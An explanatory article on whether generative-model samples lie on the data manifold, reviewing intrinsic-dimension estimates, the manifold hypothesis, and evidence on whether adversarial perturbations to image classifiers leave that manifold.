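# Do samples from generative models lie on the data manifold, away from adversarial examples?

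## What is claimed about generated, clean and adversarial images?

A generative model is a neural network trained on a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can make a classifier return the wrong label by altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*, and the unaltered image from the dataset is called a *clean image*.

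Several defences put a generative model in front of the classifier to remove adversarial alterations from images. To explain why this should work, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* that images from a well-trained generative model lie close to clean images and far from adversarial ones. They concluded that the model's latent space (the space of random inputs it turns into images) matches the "data manifold", a surface on which clean images lie. This explanation combines several claims, some much stronger than others.

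### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with separate values for red, green and blue, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. For ImageNet, a larger collection, the usual count is 150,528. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. With every value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube, and almost all of that cube is visual static. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that someone who picked random points from the cube until one looked like a natural image would in practice never finish.

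The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie in a tiny region near a low-dimensional surface, or union of surfaces, called the *data manifold*. A *manifold* may bend as a whole, but a small enough piece of it looks like ordinary flat space with a fixed number of dimensions. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper is a one-dimensional manifold. A point on the paper needs two coordinates, but a point on the curve needs only one, the distance along it. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold. The *intrinsic dimension* of the data manifold is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on it.

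Moving along the manifold changes one natural image into another, for example by turning a cat's head a little, while moving off it produces an image that no camera would record. If the manifold had 20 dimensions inside a space of 3,072, then 3,052 independent directions would lead away from it, so a small nudge in an arbitrary direction would almost certainly leave it. This is roughly why many people suspect that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

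### What makes an image adversarial

Let x be a clean image, y its correct label and h a classifier. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the correct label. Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial example x̂ as

x̂ = arg max L(h(x′), y), over all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An adversarial image is the one with the highest loss among all images within distance ε of x. Those images form a ball around x, and its radius ε is the *perturbation bound*. The distance d is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ norm of the change. A typical bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

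The image with the highest loss in the ball may still be classified correctly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) therefore require that the classifier's label change to a wrong one and that the perturbation stay within ε. People normally use the word "adversarial" in this stricter sense.

Attackers usually find such images with gradients. They compute how the loss changes with the pixel values, much as training computes how it changes with the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back into the ball after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017)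 restarted PGD from many random points in the ball and kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

An undefended network has essentially no resistance to adversarial attacks. Salvatore and colleagues report that a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, had 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.

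By this definition, an adversarial example is always close to a clean image in pixel space. Even if all 3,072 values change by the full 8/255, the straight-line distance between the two images is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. Two points picked at random from the cube are typically about 22.6 apart (Salvatore and colleagues give the expected squared distance as 512). Unless the model has memorised a photograph, a newly generated picture of a frog will normally be much further from every image in the dataset than an attacked photograph is from its original.

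Finding adversarial examples far from clean images and generated images close to them therefore requires a measure other than pixel distance. Zhang and colleagues used one that compares whole sets of images, based on a description of each image computed with a diffusion model.

### From latent vector to image

A generative model turns a *latent vector* z, a list of random numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, into an image g(z). A *generated sample* is an image g(z) whose z was drawn at random from the distribution used in training. The *range* of the generator is the larger set of images g(z) for every possible z, including latent vectors so unlikely that random drawing would never produce them in practice.

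Four types of model matter here, and they differ in the size of z.

**Generative adversarial networks (GANs)** came from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generator turns a latent vector z into an image, a discriminator classifies images as generated or real, and the two networks train against each other. (The word "adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) The latent vector is generally much smaller than the image. The experiments in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Decoder-Encoder Output Noise* (2018), for instance, used 128 numbers. A generator with 128 inputs can produce a surface of at most 128 dimensions, however large its images are, so a GAN has a thin manifold of its own, which may or may not match the data manifold.

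**Variational autoencoders (VAEs)** also normally have a latent space smaller than the image. An encoder compresses each training image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution, so that after training one can draw a new z from that Gaussian and decode it. As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues discuss, a VAE in its usual mathematical form adds Gaussian noise to the decoder's output, which gives every point in pixel space some probability. In practice, though, people tend to leave out the noise and use the decoder's output directly.

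**Diffusion models**, unlike VAEs, usually have latent variables in the same space as the images (*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2020). During training, noise gradually swamps each image and a network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. For CIFAR-10, that starting noise has 3,072 numbers, as many as the image. The well-known exception is latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, in which an encoder maps images into a smaller space, the diffusion runs there, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels (*Diffusion Models*, 2025).

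**Consistency models**, which Song, Dhariwal and colleagues introduced in *Consistency Models* (2023), shorten the diffusion process. A diffusion model can run without fresh randomness, so that each starting noise vector follows a fixed path to one image. A consistency model is a network trained to map every point on such a path to the image at its end, so it can turn pure noise into a finished image in a single pass. The latent vector is again as large as the image. Zhang and colleagues chose this type for their defence because each latent vector quickly gives exactly one image, which makes it practical to search for a latent vector that reproduces a particular image.

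The size of z matters for their conclusion. A consistency model for CIFAR-10 has a latent space of 3,072 dimensions, while the data manifold is assumed to have far fewer, so the two cannot literally match. The charitable reading is that *typical* latent vectors produce images on or near the manifold. That may well be true, but it would have to result from training, because a network with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs could in principle reach nearly every point in the cube of possible images, including adversarial examples.

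### Four statements in one

The claim breaks down into four statements:

1. Generated samples are near clean images.
2. Adversarial examples are far from clean images.
3. Generated samples lie on the data manifold.
4. Nothing the generator can produce is adversarial.

Statements 1 and 2 are about distances between sets of images, and they may be true under one distance and false under another. If both hold under the same distance, generated samples are also far from adversarial ones, so that claim is not listed separately. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the adversarial and generated sets is at least the distance between the adversarial and clean sets minus the distance between the generated and clean sets.

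A sample can be close to clean images without lying on the manifold. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) presents a detector that assumes natural images lie on the data manifold and generated ones deviate from it, with even a slight deviation being enough for detection. If that assumption is right, statement 3 is false, but statement 1 can still be true. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which concerns attacks that use a GAN to reconstruct private training data, distinguishes the "data manifold" from the "generator manifold" and treats their similarity as desirable but not guaranteed.

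Statement 4 is by far the strongest because it covers the whole range of the generator, not just its random samples. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encoder and decoder that reconstruct every point on the manifold perfectly. The encoder may still leave parts of the latent space unused, and the decoder may turn latent vectors from those parts into images off the manifold. Random draws might seldom or never land there, but an attacker does not draw at random, and neither does a defence that searches the latent space by optimisation. Even a favourable measurement on 500 random samples therefore gives no information about images that only a deliberate search would find.

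Statement 4 is doubtful as a universal rule, because *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists several attacks that use a generative model to make adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues do not explicitly assert it. They suggest that adversarial images are *difficult* to craft in the latent space of a well-trained diffusion model, and their defence includes a penalty that keeps latent vectors close to the Gaussian distribution. That penalty would be much less necessary if every image the model can generate were safe.

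### What depends on which statement

*Purification* means using a generative model to replace a possibly attacked image with a similar, clean-looking one before the classifier labels it. One common method, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation as well. For this to work, the denoising must produce a natural image with the right content. The case for purification is strongest if perturbations point off the data manifold and the model's outputs lie on it.

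The method of Zhang and colleagues instead searches the latent space. It holds the generator fixed, looks for latent vectors whose images resemble the input, and has the classifier label those images. This defence has stricter requirements. The generator's range must contain something close to the original clean image, or the result will be a picture of something else. The search must also not end at the attacked image, which would match the input perfectly if the range contained it. So the defence needs statement 4, or at least a version restricted to the latent vectors the search will visit, which statements 1 and 2 do not imply.

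Training on generated images is much less demanding. Adversarial training, the main alternative to purification, trains a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Gowal and others that adds generated samples to the training set. In their comparison table, a WideResNet from that work correctly classifies 63.38% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a perturbation bound of 8/255. This use relies mainly on statement 1, though the samples must also be varied enough and correctly labeled. Samples slightly off the manifold probably do little harm. Adversarial images in remote parts of the generator's range do not matter, because only random samples enter the training set.

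## Do natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion requires a data manifold for the latent space to match. There is good evidence that images have far fewer degrees of freedom than they have pixel values. The evidence that they form a smooth surface is much weaker, and nobody has a description of such a surface that could be used to check whether a particular image lies on it.

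### On a surface or near one

The strict form of the manifold hypothesis is that every image the data distribution can produce lies exactly on a smooth surface M, whose dimension d is far smaller than D, the number of pixel values. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) assumes this form in its analysis of attacks that reconstruct a classifier's private training images. The loose form only requires images to lie close to M.

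*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) counts M as close to the data if the average squared distance from a random data point to M is below a chosen tolerance. Without limits on M, the loose form would be trivially true, because a one-dimensional curve that winds enough can pass close to every point in the cube of possible images. The paper therefore requires M to have at most a given volume (length for a curve, area for a surface) and at least a given *reach*. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer to M than that has a single nearest point on M. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A surface that bends sharply or folds back close to itself has a small reach.

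Photographs cannot satisfy the strict form. A camera sensor adds a small random error to each pixel value, and these errors are largely independent, so two photographs of the same still scene differ slightly in thousands of values. The errors push an image in all D directions, so the possible photographs fill a thin D-dimensional layer around the surface. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its results for data exactly on a manifold but states that real images only concentrate near one. Treating images as exactly on the manifold is therefore a fair model only at noise levels well above the thickness of the layer.

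Similarly, two coordinates locate a point in a sheet of paper to the nearest millimetre, but locating it to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre takes a third.

Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, worked out how thickness affects one way of measuring dimension. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image and have a trained network predict the noise. The network cannot predict the part of the noise that runs along the surface, because the shifted point could equally well be another data point. Each of those d directions adds about 1 to the squared error. Noise that points away from the surface is easy to predict and adds almost nothing, so the total error is roughly d. If the data have thickness s, however, the expected error is at least

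d + (D − d) · s² / (σ² + s²).

Suppose CIFAR-10 images formed a 20-dimensional surface with a thickness of 1/255, one brightness level. With added noise a tenth as large as the thickness, the formula gives a dimension of 3,042, nearly the full 3,072. With noise equal to the thickness it gives 1,546, and with noise ten times as large, 50. Getting close to 20 would take noise about a hundred times the thickness, which would obscure the image. The formula also assumes that the surface is nearly flat at the scale of the noise, which is probably false at that level, so there may be no scale at which it recovers the true 20.

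### Counting dimensions from neighbours

The best-known estimates of the dimension of image datasets use only the distances between images. They are based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the data lie on a curve, doubling the radius of a small ball around the point doubles the number of data points inside it. If they lie on a two-dimensional surface, the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d.

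Let T₁, T₂, …, T_k be the distances from an image x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. If the data are evenly spread around x, the logarithm of T_k/T_j has an average of about 1/d over the nearer neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension is the inverse of that average:

m(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹, with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1.

If k = 4 and the nearest neighbours are at distances of 5, 6, 8 and 10, the three logarithms are log(10/5) = 0.69, log(10/6) = 0.51 and log(10/8) = 0.22. Their average is 0.48, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.48, or about 2.1. If the distances were 9, 9.3, 9.7 and 10 instead, the average would be 0.069 and the estimate about 14. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its edge, so the nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance.

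In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to several datasets. They combined the results for individual images by averaging their inverses. The simplest dataset, MNIST, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

| Neighbours used (k) | MNIST (784 pixel values) | CIFAR-10 (3,072) | ImageNet (150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
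| 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 26 | 43 |

The estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 nearly double as k rises from 3 to 20, but the datasets stay in the same order, and every estimate is far smaller than the number of pixels.

Since nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, Pope and colleagues tested the method on images whose dimension they could limit. They generated the images with BigGAN, a GAN with 128 latent numbers, setting most of those numbers to zero and drawing the rest at random. With 10 free numbers, the images have at most 10 dimensions. For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates settled around 10.

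The method was less accurate over a wider range. With 10,000 basenji images and k = 20, it gave 11.8 for 8 free numbers, which is more than the images can have, then 19.0 for 16 and 27.9 for 32. The estimates levelled off at 31.9 for 64 free numbers and 31.3 for 128. Some of this levelling may be genuine, because 128 is only an upper limit and the generator may not make full use of its inputs. But *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) reports similar levelling on artificial data of known dimension. There, the neighbour method gave 34 to 36 for a 50-dimensional sphere and 34 to 40 for two sets of artificial images with 100 dimensions.

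The likely cause is a shortage of data. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as much data, which is about a million times as much for 20 dimensions and about 10³⁰ times for 100. Real datasets are far too sparse, so an image's nearest neighbours are too far away for the surface between them to be roughly flat. In a more extreme case, Pope and colleagues added 2,560-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10, and the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. The estimate of 43 for ImageNet is therefore best read as a rough lower bound.

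Other methods give different answers on the same images. Pope and colleagues report intrinsic dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96 for CIFAR-10 from four estimators. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The pictures vary only in lighting and in two directions of camera movement, so the expected dimension is 3. Six estimators gave between 3.5 and 5.9, but the other two gave 10 and 26. For 6,742 images of the digit 1 from MNIST, the eight estimates ranged from 8 to 85.

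### Estimates from diffusion models

Diffusion models can be used to estimate dimension without relying on neighbours. They learn the *score* of noisy images, which is the direction in which probability rises fastest. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that, for data on a smooth manifold and very small noise, the score at a nearby point points directly toward the closest point on the manifold, so it has almost no component along the manifold.

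To estimate the dimension at an image, they add slightly different noise to it many times, compute the score at each noisy copy and collect the scores in a matrix. A standard decomposition of the matrix shows which directions the scores cover. The directions that the scores hardly cover must run along the manifold, and their number is its dimension. This method gave 98 and 100 on the artificial 100-dimensional images, where the neighbour method gave less than 40.

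For MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, against 13 to 14 for the whole dataset by the neighbour method. As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders (an encoder and a decoder, as in a VAE) with codes of various lengths. The rebuilt images kept improving as the codes grew well past 14 numbers, and the gains faded at around 150. This is decent evidence for the larger estimate, though an autoencoder may need more numbers than the manifold has dimensions if the manifold is strongly curved. If the larger estimate is right, MNIST is still low-dimensional, but 152 dimensions is about a fifth of the 784 pixels.

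These estimates also depend on the type of network, the noise level and the amount of training data. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues found in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) that their diffusion-based estimates for natural images changed with the type of network. The ranking of images was more dependable, and those with higher estimates tended to be visibly more complex and to make larger PNG files. Yeats and colleagues measured 100 cat pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, working in its compressed latent space of 16,384 numbers. The pictures seemed to occupy most of those dimensions at low noise, but shrank to a single point with dimension 0 at high noise. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes how a diffusion model with too little training data begins to memorise it and then shows fewer dimensions than the data have.

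Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in images generated by BigGAN. The classifiers needed more training images to reach a given accuracy when more latent variables were allowed to vary, but changing the images' size in pixels made little difference. If the number of training images needed depends on intrinsic dimension in this way, the success of neural networks on modestly sized image datasets suggests, without measuring it directly, that the intrinsic dimension of real images is low.

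*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares image generators whose networks predict either a clean image or a quantity that contains noise. Both kinds worked on patches of 48 numbers. On patches of 768 numbers, the same as the width of the network's internal layers, predicting the clean image still worked but predicting the noisy quantity failed badly. This would be expected if clean patches vary along only a few dimensions while noise varies along every dimension. The result supports the loose form of the hypothesis but doesn't show how many dimensions there are or whether the surface is smooth.

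### One manifold or several

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which is an odd assumption for handwritten digits, since a 1 can vary in fewer ways than an 8. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposed instead that images lie on several separate manifolds with different dimensions, roughly one for each class.

Brown and colleagues used a limitation of generators to test whether the classes really are separate. A generator is a continuous function, and its latent vectors come from a connected region. They proved that the region its images occupy must therefore also be connected. If the data form separate pieces, a single generator has to produce some images in the gaps between them, so a set of generators, one per class, should do better for the same amount of computation.

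Splitting the data by class usually improved the generated images. Brown and colleagues scored the images with the Fréchet Inception distance, for which lower is better. On MNIST, splitting by class improved the score of one type of autoencoder from 19.1 to 13.5, whereas splitting at random worsened it to 23.7. On CIFAR-10, the score was 146.7 without a split, 133.3 with the split by class and 154.7 with the random split. The split by class did much worse on CIFAR-100, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images in each class. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the random split did at least as well as the split by class.

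The test is indirect, because a single class may be easier for a small model to learn whether or not a gap separates it from the others. The evidence on dimension is more direct. Neighbour-based estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and they varied much more between classes than between random subsets of one class. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that estimates for MNIST digits ranged from 66 to 152. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) treats the difference in dimension between classes as support for a union of manifolds. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes may overlap, such as 1s and 7s, and that dimension may also vary within a connected piece, which their version of the hypothesis does not cover.

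The theorem about connected regions applies to any continuous generator, including the consistency models that Zhang and colleagues used. If images of cats and trucks lie on separate manifolds, such a generator must be able to produce images in between that lie on neither. These in-between images could be very rare among random samples.

### Low dimension without a manifold

A low estimate does not show that the data lie on a smooth surface. The neighbour method measures how fast data points accumulate with distance, and it returns a number for any set of points. For this reason, *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. Three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the meeting point looks like a piece of a straight line. A manifold also need not be low-dimensional, since a sphere in a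 million-dimensional space can have 999,999 dimensions. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine-learning researchers often misuse the term and that low-dimensional data need not have a manifold's mathematical properties.

Fefferman and colleagues designed a test for whether data lie near a manifold. The user specifies a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and a tolerance ε for the average squared distance. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reports either that some manifold fits the data when the limits are relaxed by a constant factor, or that no manifold fits when they are tightened by that factor. In borderline cases, both answers are correct.

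The number of samples required does not depend on the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially with d. One term in the formula is V/τ^d. For data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, with V = 1, τ = 0.1 and d = 20, that term is 10²⁰, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. The running time is exponential in the number of samples. These are worst-case guarantees, and a cruder method might need fewer samples and less time. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) proposes a cruder method that looks for several manifolds at several scales, but it has no comparable guarantees.

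Researchers have identified a specific shape for tiny image patches, but not for whole photographs. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which are points in a nine-dimensional space. The patches lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no inside or outside.

The lack of smoothness may not matter for much of the argument about purification. If clean images occupy a thin, low-dimensional region of any shape, most small changes will move an image off it. Smoothness is needed for more specific claims, such as that a change to an image has a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, or that an image has one closest point on the manifold to which a defence could return it. Both claims can fail at a fold or where two pieces of the manifold meet.

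### What "on the manifold" can mean for one image

Whether an image lies on the manifold depends on which manifold is meant. A scanned 7, for example, may be typical of MNIST but very atypical of ImageNet. Kamkari and colleagues make a similar point about local dimension, which depends on the manifold as well as the point.

Even a clean photograph is not exactly on the surface. If sensor noise changed each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2/255, the image would be about √3,072 × 2/255, or 0.43, from its noise-free version. By comparison, the largest adversarial perturbation at the usual bound has a length of about 1.7. A workable definition therefore counts an image as on the manifold if it is no further from the surface than clean images usually are. The surface is unknown, so applying this definition requires a substitute for it.

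The dataset is a poor substitute for the manifold because it is so sparse that a new photograph may be far from every image in it. Peng and colleagues instead use trained models, treating the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion as an approximation to the manifold of natural images. For a GAN, they compute how the image changes as each latent number changes. Those changes span the *tangent space*, the flat space that best matches the generator's surface at that image, so any alteration to the image is the sum of a part along the surface and a part away from it. For a random alteration, the part along a k-dimensional surface has about √(k/D) of the total length, or 8% if k is 20 and D is 3,072.

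Testing whether a model's samples lie on the data manifold is circular if the same model defines the manifold. Every sample from a GAN lies on the surface formed by that GAN's outputs, so this is no evidence that the sample lies on the data manifold. Using a separately trained model to define the manifold avoids the circularity, but that model has its own errors, and it may share some of them with the tested model if both learned from the same dataset.

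A diffusion model can also serve as the substitute, since near the manifold its score points back towards it. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) gives some reason for confidence, because it shows that learning where the manifold lies is far easier than learning how probable each part of it is. A model might therefore locate the manifold well while still generating some kinds of image too often. But the theory assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold. With real photographs, the noise has to be larger than the thickness of the data and smaller than the scale at which the manifold bends, and nobody knows either for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues based their comparison on diffusion scores at many noise levels, so how close their generated images appear to clean ones depends partly on which levels they included.

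## Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Most adversarial examples seem to lie off the data manifold, though its exact shape is unknown. But almost any small random change to an image also moves it off the manifold, and classifiers handle most of these changes well, so leaving the manifold is not enough to fool a classifier. It is not strictly necessary either, because classifiers also make some adversarial errors on the manifold.

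### The off-manifold view

Moving far enough along the manifold turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, but a person would not notice an adversarial perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) infers from this that such perturbations must push images off the manifold. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) calls this the "off-manifold" conjecture.

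The inference is plausible but incomplete, because a small movement along the manifold, such as turning a cat's head a little, also leaves the correct label unchanged. A classifier might still get the new picture wrong.

Feinman and colleagues took the conjecture as an assumption and built a detector on it. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a cat picture "dog", and suppose cat pictures and dog pictures occupy separate parts of the manifold. The attacked picture could then be in one of three places:

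- far from the dog part, in a region that the classifier labels "dog" although no real dog pictures are nearby;
- close to the dog part and far from the *decision boundary* (the surface where the classifier's label changes), for instance in a pocket that the dog part curves around;
- close to both the dog part and the decision boundary.

To find pictures far from the dog part, they measured how densely the training pictures of dogs surround the attacked picture x:

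K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), with the sum running over the training pictures xᵢ labelled "dog".

Here φ(x) denotes the classifier's last-hidden-layer features for x, and σ sets how quickly a training picture's contribution fades with distance. A picture far from every dog picture gets a value near zero. The density is less useful for pictures close to the dog part, so Feinman and colleagues also ran the classifier 50 times with random parts of it switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. A picture in a pocket is hard to detect with either measure. On MNIST, the combined detector rated a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy image 92.6% of the time.

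They also followed a few MNIST digits through an attack. At each step the density fell for the correct digit and rose for the wrong one, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. This is weak evidence about the manifold of images, because the attack works by changing the features used to compute the density. A better test needs a description of the image that doesn't come from the classifier under attack.

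### Low probability under a generative model

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used a generative model, independent of the classifier, to test whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They trained a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the values before it, on clean CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of all 3,072 values in an image gives the probability of the whole image. They then attacked a ResNet classifier, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and ranked each attacked image by probability against the training images.

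If T of the N training images are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). An image less probable than all 50,000 training images has a p-value of 1/50,001. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. Those of attacked images were far too low, most clearly for the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version. The effect was weaker for two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Earlier tests with maximum mean discrepancy had also shown that sets of adversarial images differ from sets of clean ones.

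This is much better evidence than a density over classifier features, because the PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks. But low probability isn't the same as distance from the manifold, since an unusual photograph can be improbable and still be a photograph. Song and colleagues also found that the PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's probability but not changes that raise it.

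They also used the model to purify attacked images, by searching near each one for a more probable image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reported an attack that cut the protected classifier's accuracy to 9%.

Li and colleagues tested the conjecture differently, by building the generative model into the classifier. Their classifier models the images of each class and picks the label under which the input is most probable. If a cat picture altered to be classified as a dog is far from every real dog picture, a good model of dogs should give it a low probability, and the attack should fail. Their classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary classifiers on MNIST and on airplane and frog pictures from CIFAR-10, and rejecting improbable inputs caught many of the successful attacks.

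This fits the conjecture, but the support is modest. Fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and in the main experiments the attacker did not know about the detector. Li and colleagues also point out that a generative model trained separately from the classifier may learn very different features, so a defence that relies on it may miss an attack that moves along the manifold.

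### Random noise leaves the manifold too

Suppose CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of 30. At a given image, one can rotate the coordinates so that 30 axes run along the manifold and the other 3,042 lead away from it. A perturbation in a random direction favours none of these axes, so on average each axis accounts for 1/3,072 of its squared length. The share along the manifold is

30 / 3,072 ≈ 0.98%,

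or about 1%. A random perturbation of length 1.74, the most that a bound of 8/255 allows, has a part about 0.17 long along the manifold and a part about 1.73 long leading away from it. The perturbation makes an angle of about 84 degrees with the manifold, even though nobody has tried to make it leave.

Song and colleagues used the PixelCNN to confirm that random noise makes images improbable. They changed each pixel value in the CIFAR-10 test images by a random amount of up to 8 brightness levels, and measured improbability as the average number of bits the model needs to encode one pixel value. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean images needed 4.5 bits per value or more, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. Yet the ResNet's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

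Accuracy was still 76% under larger random changes of up to 16 levels. Such noise has a typical length of about 2.1, more than any attack with a bound of 8 levels can reach. Yet a multi-step attack with that smaller bound reduced accuracy to 0%. The noisy images were probably further from the manifold than the attacked ones, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction relative to the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat near an image and 0.3 away from it. An attacker who knows the gradient can move the image straight towards it. Random noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions, only one of which leads to the boundary, so it typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of its length. Noise of length 1.74 therefore covers about a tenth of the distance, and it would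 need a length of about 17 to have a good chance of crossing. Real boundaries are curved, and each image has several around it, but the calculation explains why two perturbations can be equally far off the manifold and have completely different effects.

However, training on clean images does not determine how a classifier handles noise or other inputs off the manifold. Song and colleagues showed this by modifying their ResNet to give a random label to any image needing 4.5 bits per value or more. The modified classifier would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. Ordinary networks happen to handle most off-manifold directions well.

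### Measuring the distance when the manifold is known

Researchers don't have to guess the shape of the manifold if they generate the images themselves. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) does this with FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it as a 28 × 28 pixel image, so the manifold is the set of images the program can draw.

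For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the program settings that gave the closest image. They took the distance to that image as the distance to the manifold. The closest image was almost always the original one, so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation. The perturbation therefore led almost straight off the manifold.

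They repeated the test with 3,837 adversarial examples from EMNIST, a collection of real handwritten characters. The manifold of these images is unknown, so they approximated it with the flat surface through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from the adversarial example to this surface again roughly equalled the length of the perturbation.

These results show that the attacks left the manifold, but random noise would have given almost the same numbers, because nearly every direction in pixel space is almost at a right angle to the manifold. With the letter and font fixed, the FONTS program has only six settings, while the images have 784 pixels. A random perturbation would have 6/784, or 0.8%, of its squared length along the manifold, and its distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of its length. For the 50-dimensional surface used with EMNIST, the distance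 would be about 97% of the length.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made a more informative comparison. Their Squiggles dataset contains 60 × 60 pixel images of curves, and the classifier decides whether each curve crosses itself. A program turns a latent vector into 100 points along a curve, then draws the image and computes the correct label from those points. Since the image depends only on 100 points with two coordinates each, the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

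They trained a ResNet on about 66 million of these images, so that a shortage of data would not explain its errors. It classified 98.75% of clean images correctly. They then ran two kinds of PGD attack. One changed the pixels directly, by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see. The other changed the latent vector and redrew the image, so that every attacked image was on the manifold. They recomputed the correct label each time, because a change to the latent vector can turn a curve that crosses itself into one that doesn't.

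| Training and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean training images, no attack | 98.75% |
| Clean training images, pixel attack | 12.86% |
| Clean training images, most effective latent attack | 94.8% |
| Noisy training images, pixel attack | 92.84% |

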